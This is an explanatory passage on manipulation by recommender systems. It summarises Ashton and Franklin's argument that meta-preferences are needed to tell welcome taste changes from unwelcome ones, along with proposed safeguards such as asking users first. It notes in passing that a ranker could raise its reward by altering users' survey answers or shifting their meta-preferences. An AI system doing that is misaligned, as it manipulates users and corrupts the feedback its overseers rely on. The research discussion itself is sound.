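Someone also has to decide which changes are acceptable. A guitar course and a betting tipster's channel can leave the same logs. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They would look at meta-preferences, or what people want to want. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and might welcome a recommender that helped. Someone with a guilty pleasure might prefer a recommender that didn't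 encourage it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a simpler example, in which Meta would ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and use the answer in ranking.

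Such questions would let users make some of the value judgements themselves, but the answers would have the same weaknesses as other survey answers. A ranker could also raise its reward by changing how users answer. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might first shift people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how hard it would be to change them.
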